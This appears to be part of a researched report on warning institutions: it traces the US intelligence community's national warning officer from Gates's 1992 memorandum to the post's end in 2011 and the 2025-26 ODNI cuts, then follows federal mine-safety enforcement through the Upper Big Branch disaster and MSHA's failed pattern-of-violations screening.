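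The members blamed late decisions by foreign leaders, as Colby had, along with mirror-imaging and the agencies' preference for consensus. They also compared warning specialists with ordinary analysts and found that both used the same basic methods and sources, but the specialists were more likely to notice a threat because they were looking for one.

The group called the creation of the NIO for Warning a very meaningful step but "in a sense" a token approach. The directive in force at the time spread responsibility so widely that nobody below the director really had to answer for a missed warning. The agencies had let the officer become a substitute for a wider warning programme instead of its linchpin. Outside military intelligence, the national warning system was "more of an illusion than a reality".

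Yet officials on the National Security Council staff and in the Defense Department, and staff of the congressional intelligence committees, repeatedly told the group that the officer's work was often insightful and generally ahead of emerging threats. Praise from readers is weaker evidence than a count of hits, misses and false alarms, which the group did not provide. Still, the praise is compatible with the criticism, because a few capable people can write good warnings without getting anyone in the larger agencies to look for danger.

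The group made six recommendations. Gates should endorse a common warning strategy and ask every agency head to cooperate with it. He should also make the NIO for Warning his principal adviser on warning and a vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council, the body to which the NIOs belonged. Each major agency should have a small warning unit of experienced analysts with direct access to its senior managers.

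The fourth proposal was to simplify how warning was organized. The regional NIOs and the agencies' warning experts would meet at least monthly and issue a warning paper each time, and the National Warning Staff would become the officer's own support staff and work in the same place as the officer. The group also wanted warning to cover the full range of American interests, which it thought might come to include economic competitiveness, energy and the environment. Finally, it wanted Gates to rewrite the directive to match whatever he accepted. The members worried most about money because they expected the intelligence agencies' budgets to shrink.

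### What Gates decided

Gates, the Director of Central Intelligence, replied on 17 July 1992 in *Warning*, a memorandum to the agency heads. He accepted the strategy, the agency warning units and the transfer of the National Warning Staff, but rejected the wider scope. He wrote that warning meant sounding an alarm that might require policymakers to act, which was different from keeping them informed. Warning would cover events that might involve American forces, from an embassy evacuation upwards, or that might suddenly damage American interests, such as coups, wars between other countries and surges of refugees.

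He also limited warning to developments no more than six months away. This kept the officer from competing with analysts who wrote long-range estimates, and it would easily have covered Kuwait. But six months is only Gentry and Gordon's minimum. If a danger took two years to build, the officer would have had no formal duty to warn until most of the time for preventing it had passed. Proctor (2024) instead ties the timing of a warning to how long leaders need to make a decision and carry it out.

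Gates was "not persuaded" that he needed another vice chairman. He promised to give the officer the necessary authority and said he could change the post's status later if that was not enough. The officer would therefore guide warning units that still took orders from their own agencies, and work with regional NIOs of the same rank.

Gates did protect dissent. If the officer thought an assessment by the agencies was "incomplete or even misleading", he or she could add a personal view. The Watch Committee had offered no comparable way around wording its members had negotiated. Gates also wanted to hear directly from ordinary analysts and the regional NIOs, so that he would not hear only the warning officer's opinion.

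The most original part of the memorandum was its procedure for handling a warning. The NIO for Warning, or any agency's warning unit acting through the officer, could start a warning report. The report had to reach the director and the agency heads quickly, for example within an hour or two of completion. Each agency then had to send the officer a written reaction by a deadline the officer set, while another official reported on what information the agencies were collecting on the subject. The officer summarised the replies and sent everything to the director.

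Only then could the director, or the deputy in his absence, authorise sending the report to policymakers. He would also decide whether to commission a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal joint judgement by the agencies, which the NIO for Warning would write with the regional officers. Either decision would require the agencies to collect more information on the subject. Even the short follow-up reports after an estimate needed approval from the director or his deputy.

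Gates said he wanted to avoid many false alarms while ensuring that neither the agencies nor policymakers could simply brush warnings aside. His procedure was much better suited to the agencies, which had to answer in writing. Officials outside intelligence had no such obligation, unlike the recipients of some financial warnings under rules written after 2008. The memorandum also contained no equivalent of Turner's emergency route to the president.

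If the procedure had existed on 25 July 1990, the DIA and the CIA would have had to respond to Allen in writing, and the gap between a limited operation and the conquest of Kuwait would probably have become obvious within a day or two. That could have corrected the main weakness of his memorandum. But the replies would have used up some of the eight days, and Webster would then have decided whether the White House saw the warning. A cautious director could have stopped it.

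There is little public evidence of how far the agencies carried out these instructions. Gates ordered them to begin immediately, and he wanted a progress report from the chairman of the National Intelligence Council within 90 days and a review of the system's performance every six months. A staff newsletter in The Intercept's *Snowden Archive* shows that a national warning system still existed in the 2000s, with its own publications and a role for the NSA. The newsletter advertised a course on the "New and Improved" system, including "fundamental changes" that the NIO for Warning was then making. Some of the structure had therefore survived, but the officer's rules had probably changed since 1992.

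## How the warning officer's post was ended, and the dispute over who should warn

The post that Robert Gates declined to upgrade in 1992 lasted almost two more decades. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken judgement that Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction, Congress passed a law in 2004 that created a director of national intelligence to coordinate the agencies. The warning officer belonged to the National Intelligence Council, which now reported to this director, whose office is known as ODNI.

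### The end of the post

Weinbaum, Parachini and colleagues (2018) write in *Perspectives and Opportunities in Intelligence for U.S. Leaders*, a study from the research organisation RAND, that the post ended in 2011 and that warning then became the declared mission of all analysts. The date is probably right, because the team and its advisers included a former national intelligence officer and former staff of the congressional intelligence committees. But the study doesn't say who decided to end the post, and it cites no order ending it.

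James Clapper was director of national intelligence at the time, so he is the most likely person to have made or approved the decision to end the post. In February 2011 he told the House intelligence committee that, after reviewing the laws and executive orders governing his office, he had decided to "reduce or eliminate functions not required by law or executive order" that were not core missions, and to hand some others to individual agencies. *Office of Director of National Intelligence to be Downsized*, a note from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes the testimony and adds that Clapper had not yet given details.

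The warning post may well have fitted that description. Directors had created and defined it through their own directives, and the 2004 law specified only that the council should consist of senior analysts and outside experts. But neither the quoted testimony nor the RAND study links the post to Clapper's review, so the connection is an inference from the dates and his wording.

Kojm (2015), who chaired the council from 2009 to 2014, does not make the connection either when describing Clapper's reorganisation in *Change and Continuity*. Clapper appointed a National Intelligence Manager for every region and subject, each accountable for the agencies' whole effort on it, including collection and budgets. Some national intelligence officers openly opposed the plan because they feared losing stature and access to policymakers. Kojm thought the reorganisation freed them from management so that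 they could concentrate on analysis.

Kojm's article describes what changed at the council but never mentions the end of the warning post, which suggests that the council's leaders did not think the loss mattered much. It is also hard to blame the budget alone. The council's staff shrank by 6% between 2010 and 2014, but in Kojm's time it appointed its first officers for cyber issues and for technology.

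Over the same four years the council tripled the analysis it wrote for senior policy meetings, mostly in short papers. It also wrote more long formal estimates, so it did not simply switch to daily reporting. But Kojm says most of its work answered or anticipated officials' requests, and it initiated only a few major pieces a year. A warning officer's most useful work is often on a danger nobody has asked about, and those few pieces were now the main place for such work.

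The warning officer's post ended in 2011, an awkward time to give it up. Blank (2011), in *U.S. Intelligence at a Crossroads*, recalls a New York Times report that President Obama was unhappy with the lack of warning about the revolutions in Tunisia and Egypt. That complaint could have been a reason to strengthen the post or to close it as a failure, but Blank doesn't link it to either.

The Pentagon also lost an independent deputy for warning, who worked in the Joint Staff's intelligence directorate, which serves the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Proctor reports that Gentry and Gordon think the agencies came to rely on every analyst to warn when that deputy and the national officer disappeared. The military kept more of the underlying work, though. The directorate's mission statement, on the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *J2 Joint Staff Intelligence* page, still includes warning intelligence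 for the whole Defense Department, and Proctor was a senior analyst in the department's warning network before he wrote his study.

### The case for relying on every analyst

The doctrine was much older than 2011. Davis (2003) published a paper on strategic warning for the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, whose director introduced it by citing the analytic directorate's "longstanding conviction that 'every analyst is a warning analyst'". The doctrine and the warning officer had therefore existed together for years. The 2011 change removed the senior official whose main duty was to notice when the doctrine was not working.

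The best argument for leaving warning to the regional and subject teams is that their analysts study a country or a weapon every day. They know which troop movements are routine, and they see a new report before anyone in a central office does. Weinbaum and colleagues make the related argument that a central office makes warning depend on one person's standing and isolates it from those teams, so other analysts can overlook it. The Kuwait crisis gives this some support. Charles Allen's influence depended heavily on his reputation, while Pat Lang, a Middle East specialist rather than a warning specialist, reached the starker conclusion that Iraq would invade.

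Clapper's reorganisation also partly met the usual objection that when everyone shares a duty, nobody is accountable for it, because it made one named manager accountable for intelligence on each region and subject. This works less well for a danger that falls between two managers' areas or that no manager has thought of.

Defenders of the doctrine can add that separate warners duplicate the line analysts' work. Whether this is a waste depends on whether the two groups make different mistakes. Suppose a danger arises in 2% of months, and that line analysts and a warning office each catch 90% of dangers and each raise a false alarm in 10% of quiet months. If their errors are independent, together they will catch 99% of dangers, but they will also raise false alarms in 19% of quiet months, and fewer than one alarm in ten will be true. If leaders act only when both groups raise the alarm, about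 62% of these joint alarms will be true, but leaders will miss 19% of the dangers.

A second opinion can be very valuable, either as another chance to catch something or as a check on the first. It loses nearly all of that value if both groups read the same reports with the same assumptions, as the agencies did in October 1973. A separate office is therefore worth having mainly because its staff start from a different question, and they don't need to know more than the specialists.

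Davis accepted the doctrine only in part, writing that every analyst was probably a warning officer "if intent rather than effect is the standard." Through the 1980s the CIA roughly balanced immediate warning and longer-range work. When the agencies cut analysts in the 1990s, the cuts seemed to fall much more heavily on longer-range work, and after September 2001 leaders moved still more people to immediate threats. Such a shift is hard to see when every analyst is responsible for warning, because no warning unit's headcount falls.

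### Is the obstacle the analyst or the unit?

Gentry and Gordon think few people are suited to warning. In Manosevitz's summary, they hold that line analysts are not capable of it and that their managers will not support it. They blame the weakening of American warning on the loss of key posts, too much current reporting and a decline in specialised training. They have professional experience of warning and a stake in it. According to the biography in his *Diversity Dysfunction*, Gentry spent two years as senior analyst on the warning officer's staff, and he and Gordon designed and taught a strategic warning course at the National Intelligence University.

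Greg Treverton, who chaired the National Intelligence Council until 2017, agreed with Gentry and Gordon about the result. In an endorsement of their book, he wrote that treating every analyst as a warning analyst means "that nobody is a warning analyst." Endorsements are written to praise, but Treverton had run the council without a warning officer. His remedy was fairly modest. He wanted people in the agencies who would press for better practice and more training and try new methods.

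Proctor rejects the claim that warning needs a special kind of person. Cynthia Grabo's list of the qualities a warning analyst needs includes hard work, initiative, a willingness to risk being wrong and indifference to rewards. Proctor points out that neither she nor Gentry and Gordon have shown how these differ from what any good analyst needs. He thinks the difference is a habit of mind. Most analysts look for the most likely outcome, while people who are good at warning keep asking what else could happen.

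It is difficult for one analyst to both forecast and warn on the same subject. Proctor draws on Richards Heuer, who wrote the standard work on the psychology of intelligence analysis and found that people form a view quickly and give it up slowly. An analyst who has just worked out what a foreign government will probably do will struggle to imagine it doing something else. Proctor still concludes that every analyst could learn to warn. He believes that training can help and cites Carol Dweck's research on people's belief that their abilities can grow. That is weak support, because analysts can believe they are able to improve without doubting a judgement they have just published.

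He is much more pessimistic about the units they work in. Officials mostly ask for current intelligence, so branches produce it. Where managers base reviews and promotions on the number of publications, analysts have a reason to write what is quick and sure to be read. Agencies also need settled positions, and colleagues resist reopening them. An analyst may see a danger clearly, yet the branch may never publish a warning about it. The Defense Intelligence Agency came close to this in July 1990, when its daily digest stayed reassuring despite Lang's view.

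Proctor used documents, discussions with 11 people from across the intelligence agencies and notes from a workshop, which he coded for recurring themes. This is a reasonable way to learn how practitioners understand warning, but it cannot measure how often ordinary units warn successfully. His conclusion about units therefore rests on an argument about incentives. The argument is persuasive, partly because Davis and Kojm, who were not hostile to ordinary analysts, describe the same pressure to answer immediate requests.

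The disagreement affects which remedy a government should choose. If Gentry and Gordon are right, it should find the few suitable people and put them in their own unit. If Proctor is right, moving talented people will help less than changing what their managers reward, and a warning unit is useful mainly because it has different incentives.

Weinbaum and colleagues doubt that structure matters much. They think there are reasonable cases for and against a central office, but that the data agencies collect and how quickly they can interpret it now matter more. After the Islamic State seized territory in Syria and Iraq, Russia invaded Crimea, North Korea tested missiles and China built in the South China Sea, intelligence officials said they had given warning. Some policymakers replied that the warnings came too late to guide action, or that no workable response existed. These disputes took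 place after the post had ended, but very similar ones occurred while it existed, so they are weak evidence on whether its loss did harm. Better data would also not settle who is accountable for a missed warning.

### The search for a better place to put it

Proctor suggests warning specialists who coordinate work across ordinary teams, with occasional authority to assign tasks, instead of simply bringing back the old office. The agencies already keep specialists in analytic methods in much the same way, and the Pentagon's process for choosing targets, which joins intelligence staff with the officers who plan operations, could serve as a model. Separate offices struggle for attention and authority, as the warning officer did. Proctor also finds "a degree of romanticism" in the picture of a lone officer who walks in and delivers bad news, because officials are more likely to believe someone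 they already know, such as the briefer who sees them every morning or a member of their own circle.

Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy propose to solve the problem of access with a small White House team. They insist that, unlike the warning officer, the team should not belong to the intelligence agencies. Its mandate would be deliberately vague, so it could take up a danger that one department's staff regarded as another's business.

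The proposal follows from Clarke and Eddy's explanation of why people ignore accurate warnings. They look for the causes in the warning, the decision-makers, the person who predicts the danger and the critics who attack the prediction. A team in the White House could judge all of these closely, and could tell the president's staff when they were dismissing someone for a bad reason. Proctor notes that Clarke and Eddy say less about how to make a warning more convincing.

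He thinks their office would be well suited to searching for new threats and warning the president. It is unclear how the office would follow a known threat for months or years, or handle a fast-moving crisis. A dozen people cannot maintain indicator lists for every danger they identify, so they would still depend on the agencies for that. Proctor doubts that a national office is workable and prefers teams of intelligence officers and decision-makers at lower levels.

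Manosevitz, reviewing Gentry and Gordon, argues that warning mid-level officials is at least as important as warning the president, because they often decide which questions reach their superiors. This also counts against a White House office, which could leave those officials out if it served only the top of government.

Staff in the president's office are also vulnerable because they serve one president, who can replace them or close the office without asking anyone. Working close to the president helps them be heard but also makes them easier to punish. A vague mandate adds to the risk because staff have no written duty to point to when a warning is unwelcome. A short law that gave the office a fixed duty and a director with a set term would reduce the danger, though it would make the office somewhat less flexible.

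Davis wanted to bring analysts and officials closer without a new office. He argued that before September 2001 officials had received and believed analysts' warnings of a growing terrorist threat, but had not taken protective measures to match. Some observers thought officials would have committed themselves more fully if the judgement had been their own. Davis therefore proposed involving them from the start in choosing which dangers to study and in following the trends. This would help persuade officials, but they may leave out subjects that embarrass them.

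### Cuts and dismissals in 2025 and 2026

The National Intelligence Council, which once housed the warning officer, has lost staff and independence since 2025. In spring 2025 it judged that the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua had not entered the United States at the direction of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, which undercut the Trump administration's case in court. *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (Curlee and Feinberg, 2026) reports that the chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, pressed the council's acting chair to rethink the assessment, that the chair refused, and that Gabbard had him escorted out in May.

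Later in 2025 Gabbard announced a plan called ODNI 2.0. In an ODNI release, she said the office had more than doubled in size in 20 years and was "bloated with bureaucracy, inefficiencies and redundancies". Such complaints were common before she took office. The Cipher Brief's *20 Years Later, Assessing the Value of the ODNI* describes critics who thought the office added an unnecessary layer to the agencies' work. Even Curlee and Feinberg, who strongly oppose what Gabbard did, think ODNI had improved analysis only at the margins.

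Gabbard claimed to have dismissed about 500 people, 30% of the workforce, according to *Estimating the estimators*, an article in Griffin's newsletter on intelligence history. She moved the council to ODNI's headquarters and put several units that she had accused of partisanship inside it. Her plan also eliminated the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which watched for foreign interference in American democratic processes, according to PBS's *What Gabbard's ODNI cuts mean for U.S. intelligence agencies*. The center was the kind of small specialist watcher that advocates of separate warning offices favour.

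Gabbard resigned in May 2026. Bill Pulte, a housing-finance regulator with no background in national security, became acting director in June and began a second round of cuts. He removed William Ruger, the official who oversaw the council. DiMolfetta (2026), in *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup*, reported that roughly 50 people had left within days. A CBS News report that Griffin cites counted six people dismissed and 45 sent back to their home agencies.

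Curlee and Feinberg write that Pulte dismissed at least 21 of the council's career staff, "all but liquidating" it. Some of them may have returned to their agencies, where they can go on writing, but the council lost people whose job was to compare the agencies' judgements, which is how a disagreement like the one in July 1990 becomes visible. In late July Pulte announced another round of cuts, which he said brought the reduction to about 30% in a few weeks, but the New York Times doubted that cuts on that scale had happened.

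The council had still been producing unwelcome judgements that year. In March the Washington Post revealed a council report concluding that even a large-scale American assault on Iran would be unlikely to oust its leaders. The administration would not say whether anyone had briefed President Trump on it before the attack began. If nobody had, the warning failed at delivery, after analysts had detected and interpreted the problem.

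Dismissals like these are especially damaging to a system that relies on every analyst to warn, because thousands of people must be willing to write down unpopular possibilities, and all of them can see what happened to the council's acting chair. Gabbard also revoked the security clearances of 37 officers in August 2025. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that such actions are teaching intelligence staff that staying silent is the only way to keep their jobs. A dedicated warning officer would have been no safer, since one person is easier to remove than a doctrine. But the removal would have been visible, whereas nobody can count the warnings that analysts decide not to write.

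Other evidence of harm is less direct. Former officials told The Jerusalem Post, for its article *US intelligence sharing on Iran, global threats slowing down under Donald Trump*, that disruptions to intelligence sharing could leave policymakers with an incomplete picture of threats. They were predicting a failure rather than describing one that had happened, and some of them had lost influence under the changes.

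The Senate confirmed Jay Clayton as director of national intelligence in late July 2026. In October, *L'analyse se réorganise dans une ODNI en perte de vitesse* (Intelligence Online, 2026) reported that Trent Maul, who runs ODNI's analytical work, was gaining authority, although the office's relations with the CIA and the White House remained tense. With more authority, Maul could become the named person who answers for a missed warning, but only if Clayton gives him that duty and enough staff to carry it out.

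## US mine-safety monitors, from the Bureau of Mines to Upper Big Branch and after

Unlike intelligence officers, who watched foreign armies from a distance and had to persuade others to act, American mine-safety officials can enter the mines they watch. For half a century they have also been able to fine owners and order miners out of danger. This access and authority ought to make warning easier, but the officials also argue with mine owners every week and spend most of their time checking compliance with rules. They cited the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia more than 500 times in the year before it exploded in 2010, killing 29 people.

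### A bureau that could not inspect

In the first decade of the twentieth century, coal mining killed more than 2,000 Americans a year. Congress responded in 1910 by creating the Bureau of Mines in the Department of the Interior. According to the legislative history published by the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), which enforces the law today, Congress limited the Bureau's safety work to research and investigation and gave it no authority to inspect. The early Bureau was therefore close to a pure warning office. Its engineers could learn why mines exploded and tell owners, states and Congress, who were not required to act.

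Federal inspectors gained the right to enter coal mines in 1941, but only to gather information. In 1947 Congress adopted the first federal safety standards for soft-coal mines. Inspectors could report violations to the owner and the state, but MSHA notes that the law had no enforcement provisions and expired after a year. A 1952 act required annual inspections of underground coal mines and set mandatory standards, mainly to prevent major disasters. Inspectors could now order miners out when danger was imminent, but they still could not fine an owner simply for breaking a safety rule.

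On 20 November 1968 an explosion at a mine near Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 miners. The 1952 act was supposed to prevent this sort of disaster, so its supporters could hardly argue that the existing powers were enough. Early the next year tens of thousands of West Virginia miners went on strike over black lung, the disease caused by breathing coal dust. In October a House committee wrote that catastrophes in coal mines "are not inevitable".

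The Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act became law in December 1969. It required four inspections a year at underground coal mines and two at surface mines, made fines mandatory for violations and added criminal penalties for deliberate ones. In January 2010, three months before the explosion at Upper Big Branch, MSHA marked the fortieth anniversary of the act and described the act's protections as the strongest the country had ever enacted, according to ISHN's *MSHA marks 40th anniversary of landmark mine legislation* (2010).

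### Separating promotion from policing

The 1969 act strengthened the Bureau's enforcement powers, but the Bureau also had a duty to help develop the country's mineral resources. In 1973 the secretary of the interior moved enforcement into a new agency, the Mining Enforcement and Safety Administration. MSHA says the purpose was to avoid "any appearance of a conflict of interest". That wording does not concede that the Bureau had ever been lenient with an owner, and the Bureau's weak powers before 1969 are enough to explain much of its record. The separation was incomplete, because the same secretary oversaw both the new agency and mineral development.

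In March 1976 two methane explosions at the Scotia mine in Kentucky killed 23 miners and three inspectors. Federal inspectors had repeatedly cited the mine for the same serious violations, which the owner fixed each time and then let recur. Miners' union locals petitioned Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia about enforcement, according to the Byrd Center's *The Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977*. The act, which President Carter signed in November 1977, moved enforcement from the Interior Department to the Department of Labor and renamed the agency MSHA.

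The 1977 law also set up an independent Review Commission, where mine owners could appeal most of MSHA's enforcement actions, according to MSHA. The Bureau of Mines kept its laboratories and stayed in Interior. The reform therefore separated enforcing safety rules from promoting the industry, but it also put the people who studied explosions in a different department from the people who could order precautions against them.

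### A sanction for repeat offenders

Congress wrote one section of the 1977 act with mines like Scotia in mind. It covers "significant and substantial" violations, those that could contribute significantly to a serious hazard (here called serious violations). If inspectors find another serious violation within 90 days after MSHA notifies an owner that a mine has a pattern of them, MSHA orders miners out of the affected area until the owner fixes it. Each further serious violation brings another order, until an inspection of the whole mine finds none. Because each order can stop production, the sanction can cost far more than a fine.

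MSHA hardly used its power to sanction mines for a pattern of violations. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *In 32 Years MSHA Has Never Successfully Exercised Its Pattern of Violations* (2010), an audit that members of Congress requested after the Upper Big Branch disaster, sets out the history. MSHA proposed rules for the sanction in 1980, withdrew them in 1985 and finished a new version in 1990. The 1990 rule contained two limits that Congress had not asked for. MSHA would count only citations that had become final, after any appeal, and would first warn the owner of a "potential" pattern and allow time to improve.

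Mining companies supported the limit to final citations, and unions opposed it. Some people told MSHA that the limit would give owners a reason to contest every serious citation. MSHA replied that such a severe sanction required clear notice.

For almost 17 years after that, each district office screened its mines by its own methods, and none put a mine on notice. The auditors could not reconstruct much of this period because MSHA had lost or destroyed many of the records. They searched 27 boxes in the federal archive, including one whose inventory sheet read "Pattern of Violations", and found nothing on the subject.

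After three fatal accidents in 2006, MSHA decided to screen mines by computer. Three officials, including the head of the agency, tried different combinations of criteria until they had a list of mines they thought they could defend. A mine had to meet all ten criteria to be flagged. MSHA ran the screen five times between June 2007 and September 2009 and flagged 89 mines. It sent warning letters to 68 of them. District managers recommended the full sanction for nine. MSHA issued one notice, in 2008, but did not enforce it because the Review Commission had modified some of the citations it was based on.

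MSHA was short of staff, and its managers thought that monitoring each mine took too much time, so in the last two rounds they also limited how many mines each district could pursue. Ten coal mines that met every criterion got no letter solely because of these limits.

### What the inspectors knew about Upper Big Branch

Massey Energy owned Upper Big Branch, and its subsidiary Performance Coal ran it. Massey stopped longwall mining there in 2006 and resumed it in September 2009. In longwall mining, a machine shears coal from a very long face, which produces a lot of coal, methane and dust. The figures below come from MSHA's (2012) internal review of its own conduct. An unwarrantable failure is a violation that the inspector attributes to conduct worse than ordinary negligence.

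| Year | Coal produced (tons) | Citations and orders | Of these, for unwarrantable failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 658,942 | 173 | 17 |
| 2007 | 576,672 | 271 | 0 |
| 2008 | 363,923 | 197 | 5 |
| 2009 | 1,232,708 | 517 | 50 |
| 2010, to 5 April | – | 124 | 6 |

The jump in total citations in 2009 is less alarming than it looks, because production more than tripled and inspectors spent nearly twice as many hours in the mine as in 2007. The rise in unwarrantable failures, shown in the last column, is more worrying. Inspectors found 29 in the nine years to 2008 and 50 in 2009 alone. In the six months before the explosion, the mine's rate of unwarrantable failures per inspection hour was more than nine times the average for the country's other longwall mines.

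The mine stood out much less for ordinary serious violations. Inspectors found 5.4 per 100 hours there, compared with 4.0 at longwall mines nationally and 5.9 at the other longwall mines in the same MSHA district. The pattern screen relied heavily on serious violations, but the best sign that Massey was running the mine recklessly was the share of violations that inspectors blamed on its managers.

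The state governor asked J. Davitt McAteer, who had run MSHA in the 1990s, to lead an independent investigation. *Upper Big Branch* (McAteer, Beall and colleagues, 2011) describes an unstable ventilation system. Between September 2009 and March 2010 the company submitted more than 40 changes to its ventilation plan, and MSHA rejected at least six of those affecting airflow because they broke safety rules. One inspector twice evacuated working sections because the air was flowing the wrong way. An MSHA manager told investigators that the company was trying to "use duct tape to fix things instead of engineering".

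MSHA also had an older, more specific warning, which proved correct. The mine had a methane explosion in 1997 and large outbursts of methane through the floor in 2003 and 2004. MSHA engineers studied the outbursts and suggested precautions, but the district office never required those precautions. By 2009 the two district officials who knew about the outbursts had left. Nobody had put the engineers' memoranda in the files used to review ventilation plans, so the staff who reviewed a new plan that year did not know about the risk.

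### The eight missing citations

The computer screening had flagged Upper Big Branch once before, in its second round. Over the two years to September 2007, inspectors had found 11.6 serious violations per 100 hours there, against 6.19 for all underground coal mines. On 6 December 2007, MSHA sent a warning letter requiring the mine to cut its rate by at least 30% in the first quarter of 2008. The mine cut its rate to 5.7 and avoided the sanction. But it had only about 100 workers and no longwall that year, so the improvement was weak evidence of how Massey would run it at full production.

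The fifth round of screening covered the two years to August 2009, and Upper Big Branch was missing from the list. On 12 April 2010, a week after the explosion, the official in charge of the screen found that a programming error had left out eight of the mine's citations. Including them would have put the mine on the list, unless managers had found mitigating circumstances.

Even without the error, MSHA might not have had a chance to close the mine. Managers in that round could pursue no more than two mines per field office, so they might have chosen others over Upper Big Branch. If they had chosen it, MSHA would first have sent a warning letter. On the 2007 timetable, the letter would have gone out in about November 2009 and the follow-up inspection would have run into early 2010. Of the 65 mines that MSHA monitored after a letter, 61 met the improvement goal at the first attempt, as Upper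 Big Branch had done.

A letter might still have helped at Upper Big Branch. The auditors looked at eight of the ten mines that MSHA had left out because of its limits, and only three improved enough to meet the same goal. Those mines had passed the same screen, so they show roughly how many would have improved without a letter. The comparison is too small to prove much, and the success rate among the warned mines fell from 94% to 85% after three rounds of inspections. But the letters probably made owners more careful for a while, and a few months of greater care might have been enough at Upper Big Branch.

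The program had other problems besides the eight citations. When the auditors corrected its errors and ran it on May 2010 data, it identified 21 mines, while MSHA's version had identified 17. MSHA's list wrongly included one mine and omitted five that belonged on it.

### Could MSHA have prevented the explosion?

Investigators agree on the physical causes. Worn cutting bits and missing water sprays on the longwall machine allowed a small methane ignition, which set off a larger pocket of gas. That explosion ignited coal dust, which carried the blast through miles of tunnels. Mine owners are supposed to spread rock dust (powdered limestone) to keep coal dust from burning, but Massey had not spread enough.

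MSHA (2011) concluded in its accident investigation that the 29 deaths were preventable and that Massey's managers had broken the law. The company had concealed problems by warning foremen underground when inspectors arrived, recording hazards in private production reports instead of the official books, and intimidating miners who might have complained. It also under-reported injuries, and its corrected rate for 2008 was 89% higher than the one it had first given MSHA.

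The investigators disagreed about how much blame belonged to the regulators. McAteer and his colleagues argued that the company's own safety checks, MSHA and the state's mine-safety office had all failed. They faulted MSHA for treating each violation separately and never considering them together. They also pointed out that MSHA, which since 2006 had been able to fine owners up to $220,000 for a "flagrant" violation, had done so more than 125 times at coal mines but never at Upper Big Branch.

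MSHA's internal reviewers confirmed many of these failings. The district office had not forwarded eight violations that met the criteria for review as flagrant, and it had not opened special investigations into six possible cases of deliberate wrongdoing because it lacked staff. Inspectors had missed parts of the mine. But the reviewers found no evidence that the district's staff or any weakness in MSHA's rules had caused the explosion.

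At the labor secretary's request, NIOSH, the federal institute for occupational health research, chose four outside experts to assess MSHA's internal review. The Independent Panel (2012) accepted that Massey had caused the explosion, but thought MSHA's reviewers had avoided the more useful question of whether better enforcement would have prevented it. In the panel's account, no inspector could have ensured that the cutting bits were sound on a given shift. But the gas had built up because a roof fall blocked the airflow in a tunnel where Massey had not installed the extra roof supports its plan required. MSHA staff had travelled through that tunnel four times between December 2009 and the explosion without citing the missing supports.

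The argument about dust is stronger, because a methane explosion would probably have killed fewer people without enough coal dust to feed it. Inspectors saw heavy accumulations of dust and did not act on them. They also failed to sample newly mined areas or return to places that had been too wet to test. The panel thought proper enforcement would have made the dust harmless or stopped production. It concluded that timely enforcement would have reduced the chance of the explosion and might have prevented it.

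This is a more convincing account than the internal review's, because a warning body exists to prevent harm that others cause. Neither group of outsiders was entirely detached, though. MSHA had left the pattern sanction unused while McAteer ran the agency. Michael Sapko, one of the four panel members, had helped invent a dust meter that MSHA had never required mines to use.

The panel's most troubling point was that these failures were not new. MSHA had reviewed its own conduct after five earlier disasters between 2001 and 2007, and each time it found that its inspections were incomplete, its supervision was weak, and it had failed to notice when owners departed from their approved plans. Those five disasters and Upper Big Branch killed 70 miners, according to WGBH's *Report Mine Safety Agency Could Have Prevented Deadly Disaster* (2012).

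### Capture, or too few experienced inspectors?

The evidence is weak that repeated failures of this kind at MSHA came from capture, in which a watchdog comes to serve the people it watches. A captured office would not have found more unwarrantable failures at Upper Big Branch in a year than at any other mine in the country, or turned down 24 of the 75 ventilation changes the company proposed in 18 months. Staff also reported problems at least part of the way up the agency. The inspector who found the reversed air told his supervisor, who sent in ventilation specialists. In March 2010 the supervisor complained directly to Massey's corporate managers.

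Some contacts between the company and MSHA's district office were uncomfortable. Performance Coal's president would drive 40 miles to the office to ask for a quick decision on a plan, and a former supervisor in the district's ventilation section had gone to work for Massey. MSHA's reviewers considered potential conflicts of interest and said these had not affected the agency's work, but they did not publish their analysis. Nobody has produced good evidence of capture, such as a finding that managers became more lenient after Massey complained.

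The case is somewhat stronger at the level of the rules. The 1990 limits on the pattern sanction protected mine owners, and the law did not require them. But MSHA gave a reasoned defence of the limits, and the auditors said a lack of leadership under several administrations had let the competing demands of owners and unions stall the work. MSHA also faced the threat of litigation. After a district manager recommended a mine for the sanction, department lawyers reviewed all its serious citations because they expected the owner to challenge them. At three mines, this review led MSHA to downgrade citations and drop the proposed sanction.

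West Virginia's own inspectors were more exposed to political pressure, because their chain of command led to the governor's office. Massey's chairman, Don Blankenship, had spent more than $3 million in 2004 to help unseat a justice of the state's supreme court. The new justice then cast a deciding vote to overturn a $50 million verdict against Massey in a contract dispute, but the US Supreme Court ordered a rehearing without him. McAteer and his colleagues did not claim that any official had intervened in a safety case. They argued that inspectors knew it was possible, and that this could be enough to make them cautious. This is plausible, but the court case shows only that Massey sought influence over the state's institutions.

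Inexperience explains more of what went wrong. Budget cuts before 2006 had driven out many experienced federal inspectors, and a new one needs about two years of training. All but one of the lead inspectors at Upper Big Branch had joined MSHA after the 2006 disasters, and the least experienced had been there for 13 months. Senator Byrd said in May 2010 that he was perplexed, since Congress had already given MSHA significantly more money and staff. But more funding cannot quickly replace the experience an agency has lost.

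The law's requirement of four full inspections a year made the shortage worse. MSHA pulled ventilation specialists and investigators off their own work to help complete them, a kind of drift in which scheduled work crowded out the search for developing danger. The internal reviewers counted more than 4,500 pages of instructions for coal inspectors. The Independent Panel called mine inspection a job at which "few, if any, could be expected to fully succeed", and doubted that more training or more inspectors would solve the problem.

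In the last three months of 2009, only 22% of the methane-release figures in MSHA's database matched the latest air samples, so some gassy mines probably received fewer inspections than the law required. Legal delays weakened the pattern sanction across the industry. When the auditors dropped the requirement that citations be final, the screen flagged 91 mines instead of 16. However, the programming error was the immediate reason the screen did not flag Upper Big Branch.

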